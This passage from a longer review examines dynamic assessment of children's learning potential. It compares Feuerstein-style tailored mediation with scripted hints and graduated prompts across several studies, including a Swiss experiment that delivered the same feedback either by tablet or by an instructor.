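Poehner summarizes a case from Karpov and Gindis, psychologists who worked in Feuerstein's tradition. A seven-year-old girl had been diagnosed with attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, and her teachers described her as immature and limited in both thinking and language. The psychologists tested how well she could solve analogies. At the easiest level, children could move objects to find the answer. At the next level, they could see the objects but had to imagine moving them, and at the hardest level they had no such support.

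Unlike Feuerstein, Karpov and Gindis first tested the girl without help. She failed even at the easiest level. She succeeded when the examiner kept reminding her to concentrate and directed her attention to the features that mattered. In later teaching sessions, the examiner persuaded her to stop moving the objects, and she reached the second level. After that, she talked herself through the problems and no longer needed the examiner. Karpov and Gindis concluded that she had no cognitive deficiency but needed to learn to manage her attention.

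Her first test alone would have supported her teachers' low opinion of her, so the later sessions clearly added information. The diagnosis of an attention problem is a little less certain, because the examiner reminded her to concentrate but also showed her what to look at, which is help with the analogy itself. That diagnosis would be more convincing if the reminders alone had been enough. Her success without the examiner is the best evidence that she could reason, or at least learn to. Not all the other children in the series kept their new level once the help stopped.

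### What the examiner reports

After the session, the examiner writes what Feuerstein called a profile of modifiability. It describes what changed, such as the child's knowledge, ways of thinking, motivation or efficiency, and how well the changes lasted and carried over to new problems. It also describes how much help the child needed to make and keep those changes, and what kind. The examiner may use scores to describe a change, but compares the child's performance only with that child's own earlier performance.

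In Tomas's profile, the examiner might write that he can handle two features at once but tends to answer before comparing. Covering the answers helped at first, and by the sixth puzzle he no longer needed that help. The examiner might suggest that his teacher ask him to describe a problem before he tries to solve it. Feuerstein also developed a teaching programme, Instrumental Enrichment, to follow the assessment. Poehner says it involves about 300 hours of exercises, usually over two years.

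Such a profile is hard to check. Feuerstein and colleagues ask the examiner to rely on "the subjective judgment of a well-trained professional", and they doubt that measurement is a good way to evaluate human thinking.

### Whose achievement is it?

In a 1987 passage that Poehner quotes, Budoff objected to tailored help because the tester's contribution to an answer is hard to separate from "what the student actually understands and can apply".

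Deutsch (2017), in *Reliability, Validity and Educational Use of the Cognitive Abilities Profile*, reports that Büchel and Scharnhorst made a similar criticism in 1993. They argued that for this reason the device cannot give reliable results from one occasion to the next. Feuerstein had acknowledged in 1988 that it lacked this kind of reliability, but he did not consider this a serious fault in a procedure that is supposed to change people.

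Feuerstein's supporters reply, in line with Vygotsky, that the examiner is assessing the interaction itself. Feuerstein and colleagues consider the examiner at least as responsible for the change as the person taking the test.

This answers only part of the objection. Budoff's worry could be that the examiner has in effect solved the puzzles for the child. Feuerstein's procedure deals with this fairly well, because the child also works alone. Tomas, for example, might solve ten new puzzles while the examiner sits in silence.

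But a different examiner might have reached a different result. If Tomas's examiner had decided that he did not understand colours and had spent twenty minutes teaching them, Tomas might have become bored, done badly and gone home with a profile that described him as slow to learn. Calling the result an assessment of their interaction would not help him, because the school would still file it under his name.

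How serious this is depends on what the examiner claims. "Tomas solved the puzzle after I covered the answers" is a report of what happened, and his teacher can try the same thing. "Tomas learns more easily than his classmate" is a much riskier claim because it assumes that both children had equally good help. Feuerstein and colleagues say the device is not meant for comparing people, so it would be unfair to call this a failure by their own standards.

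Bad results are especially hard to interpret. Feuerstein and colleagues insist that a child's performance in a session never shows the limit of what the child could do, since the child might do better with different help on another day. This claim must often be true, and it protects children from hasty labels. But it also means that failure is hardly evidence of anything, even though success counts as evidence that a child can change.

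Other examiners who tailor their help do draw conclusions from failure. Poehner describes a case in which Peña and Gillam tested a four-year-old who spoke Spanish and English. She answered most questions on a vocabulary test with silence or "I don't know". After tailored help, she planned better and paid more attention, but her vocabulary score did not improve. Peña and Gillam concluded that her difficulty came from a language impairment and not only from an unfamiliar language or culture. Under Feuerstein's theory, they could also have concluded that the examiner had not yet found the right help. Always drawing that conclusion would prevent examiners from identifying a lasting difficulty, but if they never considered it, they would sometimes blame a child for poor teaching.

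The examiner also has a personal stake in the result. Feuerstein and colleagues write that examiners badly want the person to succeed, partly because success reflects on the examiner's own ability. This desire is excellent in a teacher, but it is worrying here because the examiner is also the only person who judges how well the teaching went.

### Several people watching one recording

Other people can check an examiner's judgement by watching a recording. Tzuriel and Samuels (2000) tried this in *Dynamic Assessment of Learning Potential* with 35 young adolescents, some with learning disabilities, some diagnosed with what was then called "educable mental handicap", and some doing normally at school. Each took eight of the device's tests, and the researchers recorded 8 to 15 hours of video per person.

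Raters then judged which deficient functions appeared, what types of help the examiner gave, and what part "non-intellective" factors, such as motivation, played. Tzuriel and Samuels describe the raters' agreement as moderate for the deficient functions and types of help, and lower for the non-intellective factors. The lower agreement is a problem for Feuerstein, who thought that fear of failure and lack of interest explained many poor results.

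Raters could give a behaviour a zero if they had not been able to observe it. Agreement was generally higher when the researchers left the zeros out, so the raters seem to have disagreed partly about whether a behaviour could be observed at all. Deutsch, who has trained psychologists and teachers in these methods for many years, suspects that some users do not know what a particular deficient function looks like in practice, and adds that the names are not always clear. Feuerstein's list includes "narrowness of the mental field" and "episodic grasp of reality", and two sensible people could easily disagree about whether a child doing a puzzle has either.

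Results from other studies vary a lot. Deutsch reports that in 1989 Samuels, Tzuriel and Malloy-Miller found 87.6% agreement on deficient functions and 91.6% on the amount and type of help. A year later, Vaught and Haywood found low agreement on two of the device's tests. Even high agreement can arise by chance if most of the ratings are the same. Two raters who each randomly marked nine out of ten functions as deficient would agree 82% of the time.

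Perfect agreement would not settle Budoff's objection either, because everyone who rates a recording sees the same examiner give the same help. It would show that people can interpret one session in the same way, but not that a second examiner would have produced a similar session. If the examiner had wasted twenty minutes teaching Tomas his colours, all the raters might correctly agree that he had help with colours and made no progress, without knowing what another examiner might have discovered.

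To find that out, researchers need more than one examiner. They could have two examiners assess the same child, but by the second session the child would already have learned from the first. They could also randomly assign many children to examiners. If one examiner's children regularly turned out to be quick learners and another's did not, the examiners would probably be the reason. This would show average differences between examiners, but not how much a particular child gained or lost by getting one examiner instead of another.

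According to Deutsch, Haywood does not want to standardize the help, but he insists that the tests must give reliable scores when people take them without it. Otherwise, a better score after the help could be due to chance. This seems a sensible minimum, although it does not check how the examiner gives the help.

Feuerstein and colleagues acknowledge that comparisons are difficult because individual sessions vary with the examiner. They also developed a group version with a more fixed procedure, which they consider better for research but less revealing about each person. They take a strong group performance as a good sign, but require an individual assessment before anyone draws conclusions from a weak one. A large school could therefore use the group version to decide who needs the longer individual session.

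### A planned lesson with room to respond

Peña, Iglesias and Lidz (2001), in *Reducing Test Bias Through Dynamic Assessment of Children’s Word Learning Ability*, looked for a compromise between a script and free conversation. They wanted to distinguish children with weak language ability from those who were simply unused to the test. They worked with 79 children aged around four, most of them Latino and the rest African American, in Head Start, an American preschool programme for low-income families.

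On the test, children had to name pictures with a single word. Earlier research had suggested that adults in some Latino and African American communities rarely ask young children for such names and more often ask for things like comparisons and explanations. A child from one of these communities might know an object well but get no point for describing what it does.

Between a first and a second test, the children at one centre had two half-hour lessons in pairs, while those at another centre had only their usual classes. The three people who taught the lessons used the same toys, books and themes, and followed a script for the main steps. They said the lesson was about "special names" (intentionality), explained that such names help people know what they are both talking about (meaning), and asked about names the children used at home (transcendence). Within this plan, they could respond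 to what each child said and did. At the end, they told the children what improvements they had seen.

After each lesson, the teachers also rated the child on a checklist of thirteen items, such as whether the child planned, corrected mistakes and kept going when frustrated. After the second lesson, they rated how responsive the child had been, how well the child applied new strategies, and how much effort the teaching had taken them. The effort rating is a clever response to Budoff's problem. Peña and colleagues could not remove the examiner's contribution, so they asked the examiner to estimate it. However, a tired examiner may overestimate the effort a child required.

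To decide which children really had low language ability, the researchers combined parents' and teachers' views with a developmental test and observations of the children at play. They scored this information only at the end of the study so that it would not influence the people working with the children.

Among the children who had the lessons, those with typical language ability improved from an average of 73 to 84 on the naming test, where the norm is 100. Those with low ability stayed at 66. At the other centre, the typical children went from 75 to 71, so neither ordinary classes nor a second attempt at the test can easily explain the improvement. When the researchers left out the nineteen test items that had appeared in the lessons, the typical children who had the lessons still improved from about 8 correct answers to 13, so they had not simply memorized the words they were taught.

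The first test could barely tell the two groups apart. With an ordinary cut-off, it would have put 39 of the 43 typical children in the low-ability group. With the cut-off that gave the most correct classifications overall, it would have missed all nine children with low ability. Peña and colleagues classified 48 of the 52 children correctly by combining the second test with the ratings. They identified 7 of the 9 children with low ability (a sensitivity of 77.8%) and 41 of the 43 typical children (a specificity of 95.3%).

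The overall accuracy of 92% is less impressive than it looks, because calling every child typical would have been right 83% of the time. The researchers also fitted their formula to the same children they then classified, so it would probably do somewhat worse with new ones. With only nine children in the low-ability group, a single child changes the sensitivity by eleven percentage points. Even so, the lessons evidently revealed a difference that the first test had not shown.

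A second person used recordings of eight sessions to rate how well the teachers had followed Feuerstein's principles. Her ratings matched the original ones exactly 87.5% of the time and were never more than one point away. The classification, however, used the teachers' ratings of the children. The teachers had practised rating children from videos until they reached 90% agreement, but the researchers reported no similar check on the ratings made during the study.

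The design also leaves open whether tailoring the help mattered. The researchers did not assign children to the centres at random, and the comparison group had no special lessons. A completely scripted lesson about "special names" might have worked just as well, but the researchers would have needed a third group that received such a lesson to find out.

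## Preschool experiments comparing scripted and tailored help

Unlike Peña and colleagues, a few researchers compared scripted and tailored help for preschool children. Scores were higher with tailored help each time, but the lessons also differed in other ways, so it is hard to say what caused the higher scores.

### Sixty children in three groups

Vanderbilt University's *Learning Potential Assessment for Preschool Children* (1983) reports an experiment with 60 children who were academically at risk or, in the language of the time, "mildly mentally retarded". The researchers compared a static test, graduated prompts and tailored help in Feuerstein's style. They used the word "mediation" only for the tailored help.

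The researchers classified children as learners or nonlearners and measured how well they worked alone, how long their training took and how often their attention wandered. The children also took a first test, and a transfer task after the training.

Children in both groups that got help showed potential to learn that the static test had missed. This was almost bound to happen, because a child who gets no help has little chance to show that she can learn. More interestingly, the children who had tailored help did better on the transfer task than both those who had graduated prompts and those who had only the static test.

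One possible reason is that graduated prompts teach as little as possible. Suppose a girl gets a puzzle wrong, then solves it when the examiner tells her to look again. The examiner stops there, so she may never hear the rule that would help her with a different puzzle. An examiner who tailors the help might ask how she solved it and point out that the same method works elsewhere. She would then probably do better on a transfer task.

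The Vanderbilt researchers checked whether the tailored group had spent longer in training and found that training time did not account for the results. But training time is a poor measure of how much teaching a child received. In ten minutes, one examiner might read out five short hints and spend the rest of the time watching the child try, while another might explain almost continuously.

Training time is also misleading because children who find a task hard take longer over it. Suppose one child trains for 10 minutes and scores 8 on the transfer task, and a slower child trains for 20 minutes and scores 6. More training seems to go with lower scores, but the slower child might have scored only 3 without the extra 10 minutes. An analysis that corrects for training time can therefore miss a benefit of extra teaching.

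### Taking tailored help apart

Feuerstein's style of help combines many components. Symons and Vye, in *Instructional Components of Mediational Dynamic Assessment*, tried to find out which of them matter. They gave the Stencil Design Test to 100 four-year-olds from daycare centres and preschools in London, Ontario. In this test, children copy a coloured design by stacking cut-out cards.

Symons and Vye divided the teaching into three components: familiarizing children with the materials, teaching them rules for the task, and giving them elaborated feedback, which tells a child more than whether an answer is right. For example, an examiner might first familiarize a boy with the cards by letting him name their colours and shapes, then teach him the rule that the last card he puts down will be on top. If he then chose a blue card instead of a red one, the examiner might say that the shape was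 right and ask him to check the colour. Different groups got different combinations of these components, and one group got no teaching.

Feedback was the most effective component. Every group whose teaching included it did better than the untaught group on both the Stencil Design Test and the similar Animal Stencil Test, after the researchers adjusted for the children's scores on the first test. Because this happened with several combinations of components, it is unlikely to be a chance result in one small group.

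The improvement did not carry over to two less similar tasks. In one, from a well-known intelligence test for young children, the children matched coloured pegs to animals using a key. In the other, they sorted blocks by features such as size and colour. Both tasks reward careful comparison, and children who had learned this as a general skill should have improved at least a little, so they seem to have learned only how to do stencil puzzles.

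A supporter of Feuerstein could answer that training on one kind of puzzle is too little to change how a child thinks. That is quite possible, but if so, an examiner who sees a child improve at one kind of puzzle should not conclude that the child's thinking has changed in general.

Day (1997), in *Comparison of Static and Dynamic Assessment Procedures*, tested and trained 84 preschoolers on two tasks, copying designs with blocks and saying how things are alike. The statistical model that best fitted the results kept the two tasks separate. A child who learns quickly with blocks may therefore be an ordinary learner with words, so the label "learner" needs to specify the task.

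David Tzuriel, an Israeli psychologist who developed several dynamic tests for young children, also considers feedback important. In the journal issue that Lebeer and János edited, he argues that children who are doing badly often fail to connect what they did with what happened next, so trial and error can get in the way of learning. He wants examiners to comment on correct and partly correct answers as well as wrong ones, so that children learn to correct themselves. Graduated prompts usually come only after a wrong answer, so a child who succeeds by luck isn't told why the answer was right.

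Feedback also depends most on the individual child. A designer can write the familiarization and the rules in advance for everyone, but useful feedback has to fit what the child has just done. Symons and Vye's result is therefore some evidence for responding to the child. It is weaker evidence for letting the examiner decide how to respond, since a stencil puzzle has a limited number of cards and a designer could prepare a comment for each likely mistake.

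Their work also makes the Vanderbilt result harder to interpret. If "mediation" includes rules that are the same for everyone, the tailored group may have done better partly because it was taught those rules. Graduated prompts that included the same rules might have worked nearly as well.

### A script that did not help

Missiuna and Samuels (1989), in *Dynamic Assessment of Preschool Children with Special Needs*, compared individualized with scripted teaching more directly. The comparison goes back to Missiuna's master's thesis, *Dynamic assessment of preschool children with special needs* (1986), which Samuels supervised at the University of Calgary. The children had various language, behaviour and learning difficulties. They took a test by Tzuriel and Pnina Klein that involves completing analogies with coloured blocks. For example, if a large red circle goes with a small red circle, a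 large blue square goes with a small blue square.

The procedure had four phases: a baseline, a first test, teaching and a second test. In the teaching phase, 21 children got help that was tailored to their difficulties and emphasized strategies they could use on other problems. Another 16 got scripted instruction when they needed help, whatever the difficulty was. The two groups had almost identical scores on the first test. On the second, the children who had tailored help did significantly better, while the other children's scores had not changed.

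It is odd that the script had no effect, because scripted help usually does some good, as graduated prompts did for the Dutch children. Missiuna and Samuels' script may have been poor in general, or only poorly suited to these children. One script is less likely to suit a group whose difficulties vary so much, and the gap between scripted and tailored help might well be smaller among children without special needs.

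In the summary of their article, Missiuna and Samuels give a total of 43 children, but the two groups add up to only 37. They don't explain there what happened to the other six, who may have dropped out, missed a session or not fitted either group. If all six had originally been in the scripted group, which is only a guess, the groups would have started with 21 and 22 children, and the scripted group would have lost more than a quarter of its members. With groups this small, losing six children could change the result noticeably if they were unusually quick or slow learners.

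Missiuna and Samuels did not assign the children to groups at random, either. The groups had similar composition and first scores, but this is less reassuring in dynamic assessment than in most other fields. Dynamic assessment is based on the belief that children with the same score can differ greatly in how well they learn. If that is true, two groups with equal first scores might not have learned equally well from the same lesson.

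Missiuna and Samuels suggested that the individualized help might have worked for two reasons. The examiner gave specific feedback on what the child had done, where the script offered only general feedback, and also addressed why a solution was right. The first suggestion agrees with Symons and Vye's finding. Yet both kinds of help could be scripted. Carlson and Wiedl's examiners asked standard questions about why an answer was right, and a computer can select specific feedback by the type of error. If Missiuna and Samuels are right about what helped, their study supports writing better scripts more strongly than it supports doing without them.

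### Higher scores and better measurement

A later vocabulary experiment, reported by Kester, Peña and Gillam (2001) in *Outcomes of Dynamic Assessment with Culturally and Linguistically Diverse Students*, compared three ways of teaching preschoolers to name pictures. Children received direct instruction, lessons in Feuerstein's style or a mixture of the two. A fourth group took the test twice without teaching and did not improve. All three taught groups did better than the untaught group on the second test, but children who had Feuerstein-style or mixed lessons improved more than those who had direct instruction.

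This partly fills the gap that Peña and her colleagues left, because it compares Feuerstein-style teaching with another kind of teaching. But direct instruction and Feuerstein-style lessons differ in what they teach as well as in how closely they follow the child. A scripted lesson can also explain why names are useful and how to remember them.

Kester and her colleagues concluded that these methods help children perform at their "optimum level" during the assessment. That may be true of some children. A girl who describes cutting when she sees scissors may need only a short explanation to show that she knows the word. Another girl might learn the word during the lesson. Both girls' scores go up by one point, even though only the first girl knew the word beforehand.

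Higher scores after a lesson are good news for a teacher, but they help someone measure how well children learn only if they also distinguish better between the children. Suppose three children score 4, 5 and 6 on a first test and 9, 10 and 11 after a tailored lesson. The lesson was worthwhile, but it left their order and the gaps between their scores unchanged. If a different lesson had produced scores of 11, 5 and 9, the examiner would have learned something new about the children, provided the new order was right. If every child had got full marks, the scores would not have distinguished between them at all.

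Comparing average scores, as these experiments mostly did, therefore cannot settle which kind of help gives the better measure. Researchers need other information about the children to compare the scores with. Peña, Iglesias and Lidz had separate judgements of each child's language ability, but they did not test a scripted lesson. Day found that first-test scores and measures of learning together predicted later performance on each task better than either did alone. This supports dynamic assessment over static tests but does not show which kind of help is better.

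Tzuriel and his colleague Carl Haywood proposed a stricter test of whether dynamic assessment is valid. One group of children would take both static tests and a dynamic assessment, and another group would take only static tests. Some of the children in the first group would then get schooling that matched the help that had worked for them in the assessment. If dynamic assessment is valid, the static tests should predict the other children's results quite well, but many of the poor results they predict for the children with matched schooling should not occur.

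This deals with cases like Olivia's, where the school changes nothing. But it has the same weakness as the preschool experiments. Children who get extra schooling may do better because the schooling is good, whether or not it matches their assessment. To rule this out, another group would need schooling of the same quality and length that was not based on the assessment.

### Exchanging the hints

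A similar change would separate the effect of tailoring from that of the amount of teaching. Researchers could give each child the help that an examiner had tailored to another child. This design is called a yoked control because it pairs each child in one group with a child in another. Studies of computer tutoring have used it.

The researchers would first give all the children the same test and put those with similar scores into sets of four. They would then randomly assign one child from each set to each of four groups. An examiner would tailor the help to the first child and record the wording and timing of every hint. The second child would get the same help, even where it did not fit. The third would get a good set of scripted hints, and the fourth would get none. All four would take a second test and a transfer task, and the markers would not know which group each child was in.

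Suppose the average gains on a test of twenty items were as follows.

| Group | Help | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Tailored | Chosen for this child | 8 |
| Borrowed | Chosen for the partner | 6 |
| Scripted | Same list for everyone | 3 |
| Untaught | None | 1 |

An ordinary experiment, with only the tailored and scripted groups, would find a difference of 5 points. The borrowed group shows that 2 of those points came from fitting the help to the child. The other 3 presumably came from more or better information, which the designer could add to the script. If the borrowed and tailored groups had gained equally, the examiner's skill at choosing hints for a particular child would have made no difference to the scores.

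Feedback is the hardest part of the help to exchange. An examiner cannot tell a child that her answer is right just because her partner's was. False feedback would harm the group given borrowed help and make tailoring look better than it is. The researchers could tell every child truthfully whether an answer was right and exchange only the explanations and hints. But Symons and Vye's results suggest that detailed feedback is the most useful part of the help, so the researchers would have to leave some of it out or accept that some children will hear comments that make no sense.

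The partner may also get the wrong amount of help. If the first child learns quickly, the examiner will soon stop, and a slower partner will get too little. A slow child's partner may have to sit through explanations he does not need. Tzuriel lists deciding when to stop among the judgements that examiners have to make themselves. The 2 points would therefore include the benefit of getting the right amount of help as well as the right content. An extra group could separate the two benefits if its examiner gave borrowed hints but chose when to stop.

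The experiment would also need many more children than the earlier ones. If the children's gains had a standard deviation of 4 points, the researchers would need roughly 64 children in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference, or 256 children across four groups. The matching could reduce this number somewhat. With groups of 21 and 16, Missiuna and Samuels could reliably detect only a large difference.

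Finally, the examiners' manner could affect the result. Someone talking with a child usually sounds more interested than someone reading out another child's hints, and four-year-olds notice the difference. To prevent this, the examiner who chooses the hints could sit in another room and send them to a colleague, who would read them to both children without knowing which child they were chosen for. The colleague might still guess when a hint made no sense. A computer would deliver every hint in the same way, but children may not respond to a computer as they do to a person. Researchers in Switzerland studied this by having both give the same graduated feedback.

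## The same graduated feedback from a person and from a computer

In *Differential Effects of Social and Digital Feedback Interventions*, Büchli, Beckmann and Troche (2026) gave puzzles on tablets to 279 Swiss fifth and sixth graders, who were eleven on average. Within each school class, they randomly assigned the children to three groups. The tablet gave graduated feedback to 107 children, an instructor sitting beside them gave the same feedback to 82, and the other 90 took a static test with the same puzzles. Two weeks later, everyone took the static test.

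This design avoids two weaknesses of the preschool experiments. Children were randomly assigned to groups, and the same software selected the feedback for both feedback groups. Better hints should therefore not explain any advantage for the children with an instructor.

### How the program selects the feedback

Each puzzle has four boxes in a square, and the last one is empty. The others contain a large shape, a trapezium and a dot. Between the first box and the second, the large shape may turn, the trapezium may travel around it, and the dot may move along its inside edge. The child works out what changed and applies it to the bottom row, then chooses from eight answers. The first six puzzles have one of these changes, the next six have two, and the last four have all three.

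These sixteen target puzzles come in pairs of equal complexity, and a child who makes no mistakes sees no other puzzles. After a mistake, the program switches to a practice puzzle with the same rules but different starting positions. If the child gets the practice puzzle wrong too, the program starts giving feedback.

| Error on a practice puzzle | Feedback |
|---|---|
| First | The answer is wrong, so look again |
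| Second | A video about the rule the child got wrong |
| Third | A video that demonstrates every rule in the puzzle |
| Fourth | The solution, with a request to think about why it is right |

Suppose Lena solves each of the first six puzzles on her first attempt, which takes six steps. In the seventh, the trapezium and the dot both move. She gets the trapezium right but puts the dot in the wrong place (step 7), so the program gives her a practice puzzle. She misplaces the dot again (step 8) and learns only that her answer is wrong. After she misplaces it once more (step 9), a video explains how the dot moves and leaves out the trapezium. Her third attempt at the practice puzzle is correct (step 10).

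Because she made mistakes on that practice puzzle, Lena gets a second one, which she solves immediately (step 11). She then returns to the target puzzle she missed and solves it and its partner (steps 12 and 13). If she had made another mistake on either target puzzle, she would have had to do practice puzzles before the next pair. If she makes no more mistakes, the other eight puzzles take eight steps, and she finishes in 21 steps. The minimum is 16 and the maximum is 120.

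If Lena had misplaced the trapezium instead of the dot, her first video would have been about the trapezium. As in the computerized test of Spanish grammar, the help depends on the child's mistakes but is still scripted, so any two children who make the same mistakes in the same order get the same help. The program can register that Lena misplaced the dot, but not whether she moved it the wrong way or forgot about it while thinking about the trapezium, so she would see the same video in either case.

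Büchli and colleagues made 26 videos to cover the different mistakes and rules. The videos use a model puzzle rather than the one the child is stuck on, so the child still has to apply the explanation. The program also rearranges the answers after each failed attempt, which makes it harder to find the right one by elimination, though a child can still guess it by luck.

### The Leipzig computer tests

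The Swiss researchers modelled their test on ADAFI, a test of figure series from Leipzig. One of them, Jens Beckmann, had taken part in the Leipzig work. ADAFI is part of the *Adaptive Computergestützte Intelligenz-Lerntestbatterie (ACIL)*, or "adaptive computer-based intelligence learning test battery", which Guthke, Beckmann and colleagues (1995) published. The battery also covers analogies and number series.

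Schreiber's (2002) dissertation on detecting dementia early, *Zur Optimierung der Testing-the-Limits-Strategie in der Demenzfrüherkennung*, describes how ADAFI works. The person sees a row of coloured figures with one missing and picks the missing figure from five answers. Only the colour or only the shape matters in the easiest series. Both matter in later series, and the hardest add a third feature, such as the pattern inside the figures.

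The designers built each wrong answer to show what the person had missed. Someone who picks a figure with the right colour but the wrong shape presumably understands how the colours change. The program then shows the sequence of shapes without the colours and leaves it on the screen under the original puzzle. If the person has missed two features, one hint covers both. The five hints in the Leipzig language test, by contrast, come in the same order whatever the mistake.

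ADAFI responds to the type of mistake sooner than the Swiss test does. Its first hint is about the missed feature, whereas Lena was first told only to look again. ADAFI also allows between two and four hints, depending on how many features matter, and the last one is always the solution. After a mistake on a target puzzle, ADAFI sends people back to easier puzzles, while Lena's practice puzzles were as complex as the one she had missed.

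The designers estimated how hard each puzzle was by calculating the complexity of its series from the shortest formula that could generate it. A series with three colours, each used twice in a row, three repeating shapes and alternating solid and hollow figures has a complexity of 9. Schreiber reports that on an older Leipzig test, such values correlated at about 0.75 with how hard 200 people found the puzzles. The calculation therefore orders the puzzles reasonably well, though some will be harder than their formula suggests.

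ADAFI also combines puzzles and hints into a single count of steps, from 12 to 132. As with Jonas and Petra's 18 hints, people with the same total can have performed differently. In Schreiber's example, one person struggles in the middle and then solves all the hardest puzzles alone, while the other struggles only with the hardest.

A computer can also adapt a test by estimating the child's ability. Navarro, Mourgues-Codern and colleagues (2018), in *Integrating Curriculum-Based Dynamic Assessment in Computerized Adaptive Testing*, combined this method with graduated prompts in a reading test for Chilean schoolchildren. Each question has a curve that gives the probability of a correct answer at every level of ability. After each answer, the program updates its estimate of the child's ability and selects the question that should make the estimate most precise. This finds a child's level efficiently,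 but knowing only whether an answer is right or wrong gives little information about which explanation the child needs, and ADAFI's wrong answers are more useful for choosing one.

### Scores after two weeks

At the retest, the static group solved an average of 6.4 of the sixteen puzzles, up from 5.3 the first time. The children who had received feedback from the tablet averaged 7.8, and those who had worked with an instructor averaged 9.7. Researchers often report such differences as *d*, which is the difference divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary. The tablet group was ahead of the static group by a *d* of 0.36, a fairly small effect, and the instructor group was ahead of the static group by 0.84, a large one. The instructor group was ahead of the tablet group by 0.50. All three differences were statistically significant.

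Feedback from the tablet therefore added about 1.4 puzzles, and getting it from a person added almost 2 more. These are differences between groups. Nobody can calculate how much a particular child gained, because the feedback groups did not take the static test at the start. But the children's earlier school grades were almost the same in all three groups, so one group probably did not begin far ahead.

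The retest used the target puzzles again, so some children may have remembered a few answers. But memory cannot easily explain the whole effect, because only 36% of the children with feedback had reached the hardest puzzles in their 32 minutes. Büchli and colleagues think the others had learned strategies they could apply to new puzzles. That is plausible, and separate scores for the puzzles each child had never seen would strengthen the case.

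The instructors also changed the results of the first session. Because many children ran out of time, the researchers expressed each child's steps as a percentage of the maximum possible up to the last puzzle the child reached. The average was 48% with the tablet and 35% with an instructor, a difference of almost 0.9 standard deviations. This percentage is meant to measure how well a child learns, but it depended heavily on whether a tablet or an instructor gave the feedback. A school that tested half its pupils with tablets and half with instructors could not fairly compare their scores, even though the script was the same. To make a scripted test reproducible, its designers have to specify both the script and whether a person or a computer delivers it.

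### What the instructors added

Büchli and colleagues doubt that an adult's presence alone made the difference, since an experimenter was in the room with all three groups. They suggest that constant contact with the instructor kept the children motivated and made them pay attention to the feedback. A child can more easily ignore a video played through headphones than an adult explaining something from the next chair. The program also let children skip videos they had already seen. Children sitting next to an instructor may have skipped fewer, in which case they received more help in addition to being more engaged.

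But the children with tablets worked in groups of up to five, while those with an instructor had an adult to themselves. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of human feedback from the effect of individual attention. Researchers could test this by having an adult sit silently beside each child who gets feedback from a tablet. If these children did as well as those who got feedback from an instructor, attention would be the more likely cause.

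The comparison also depends on how closely the instructors kept to the script. They had extensive training and gave the explanations live while the tablet played the same videos with the sound off, so the pictures and the order of the feedback were the same in both groups. But the researchers report no recordings of the sessions or ratings of what the instructors said. An instructor might have pointed at the dot, said "nearly" or slowed down when a child frowned. Even small changes like these are a form of tailoring, which the design was meant to exclude.

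Such departures are hard to avoid. Guidelines that Büchli and colleagues cite recommend that feedback in these tests contain neither praise nor reprimand. An adult sitting beside a struggling eleven-year-old may still offer one or the other, which prerecorded feedback can always leave out. Schreiber warns that even trainers with fixed instructions and materials do not give everyone exactly the same help. A second person could listen to a sample of recorded sessions and mark every departure from the script, as Peña's team did for eight of its preschool lessons.

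Assuming the instructors mostly kept to the script, the experiment isolates the effect of how the help was delivered. It does not test whether an examiner can choose better help, because the program chose it for both groups. For example, the videos explain the dot's movement by referring to the "thick" and "thin" ends of the large shape. A child who does not understand which end is thick will hear the same word again in the next explanation. An examiner in Feuerstein's tradition would notice the confusion and point to the end, or call it something else. The instructors were not supposed to do this, so the *d* of 0.50 does not reflect any benefits or mistakes that such freedom might bring.

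The result also makes it more likely that the examiners' manner affected the scores in the preschool experiments. If delivery alone can change scores by half a standard deviation, some of the apparent benefit of tailored hints could have come from the conversation around them.

At least two related earlier experiments did not find the same advantage for humans, though Büchli and colleagues knew of no previous experiment that had compared computer and human feedback in dynamic testing. In *Computerized Dynamic Testing* (2011), 54 eight-year-olds got graduated prompts from either an examiner or an electronic console, and their performance did not differ significantly. This does not contradict the Swiss result, because with about 27 children in each group, the researchers would have had less than an even chance of detecting a *d* of 0.50.

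The other experiment found the opposite. In *The effects of mediation in computer assisted dynamic assessment* (2002), 60 kindergarten children got help in Feuerstein's style, half with a multimedia program and half with only an examiner. Those who used the program improved more, but the researchers had designed it specially, while the other children took the ordinary test it was based on. The pictures and animations, or the novelty of using a computer in 2002, may explain the better results. In the Swiss experiment, both feedback groups used a tablet, so novelty could not favour either.

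### School grades

Büchli and colleagues expected the two feedback versions to match school grades more closely than the static test did. They used each child's average grade in mathematics, German and a subject that combines science and social studies. These grades came from the previous school year, so the comparison did not test whether the scores predict later grades.

The table gives the correlations between the first session and these averages. It leaves out the minus signs for the feedback versions, where fewer steps mean a better result. Swiss grades go from 1 to 6, and 4 is a pass.

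| Version | All pupils | Without averages above 5.5 | Without averages above 5.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static test | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| Feedback from the tablet | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| Feedback from an instructor | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.10 |

Among all the pupils, neither feedback version correlated with grades more strongly than the static test did. The researchers then noticed on a graph that the pupils with the best grades might account for much of the static test's correlation. When they excluded these pupils, the static test's correlation nearly disappeared, while the tablet version kept most of its correlation.

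This would be useful if it were confirmed, because schools mostly use such tests for pupils who are struggling. But the researchers had the idea only after looking at the data, and they did not formally compare the reduced groups because leaving out the best pupils distorts the correlations. At the strictest cut-off, 63 pupils remained in the static group and 73 in the tablet group, so the difference between 0.14 and 0.34 could easily be due to chance.

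Oddly, the instructor version matched children's grades least, even though it helped them most. The difference between 0.23 and 0.48 is just short of statistical significance by the usual two-sided test, so it may not be real. If it is, the reason may be, as Büchli and colleagues suggest, that grades depend partly on whether children can keep themselves working. The instructors helped them do this, which would have hidden a difference that matters at school. The researchers add that the weaker match could be good news, because the test may have measured potential that grades don't reflect.

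The optimistic interpretation could fit almost any result, because a close match with grades would be taken to show that the test works, and a poor match to show that it had found hidden potential. Another possible explanation is that some instructors were more encouraging than others. There is no clear sign of this, since it would have spread out the children's scores, and the scores were no more spread out with instructors than with tablets.

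Last year's grades may be the wrong comparison for a test of learning. *On validating the diagnosis of intellectual learning ability* (Beckmann and Dobat, 2000) instead looked at how well seventh and eighth graders learned from standardized computer lessons related to their schoolwork. Learning tests helped predict this beyond what intelligence scores and prior knowledge could predict. Giving the Swiss children similar lessons could show whether those who did well with an instructor but had poor grades learned more than their grades suggested. Some of the children would need to take the lessons alone and others with an adult beside them, because a child who learns well only in company may still struggle in a class of twenty.

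## Fixed hints and open dialogue in second-language assessment

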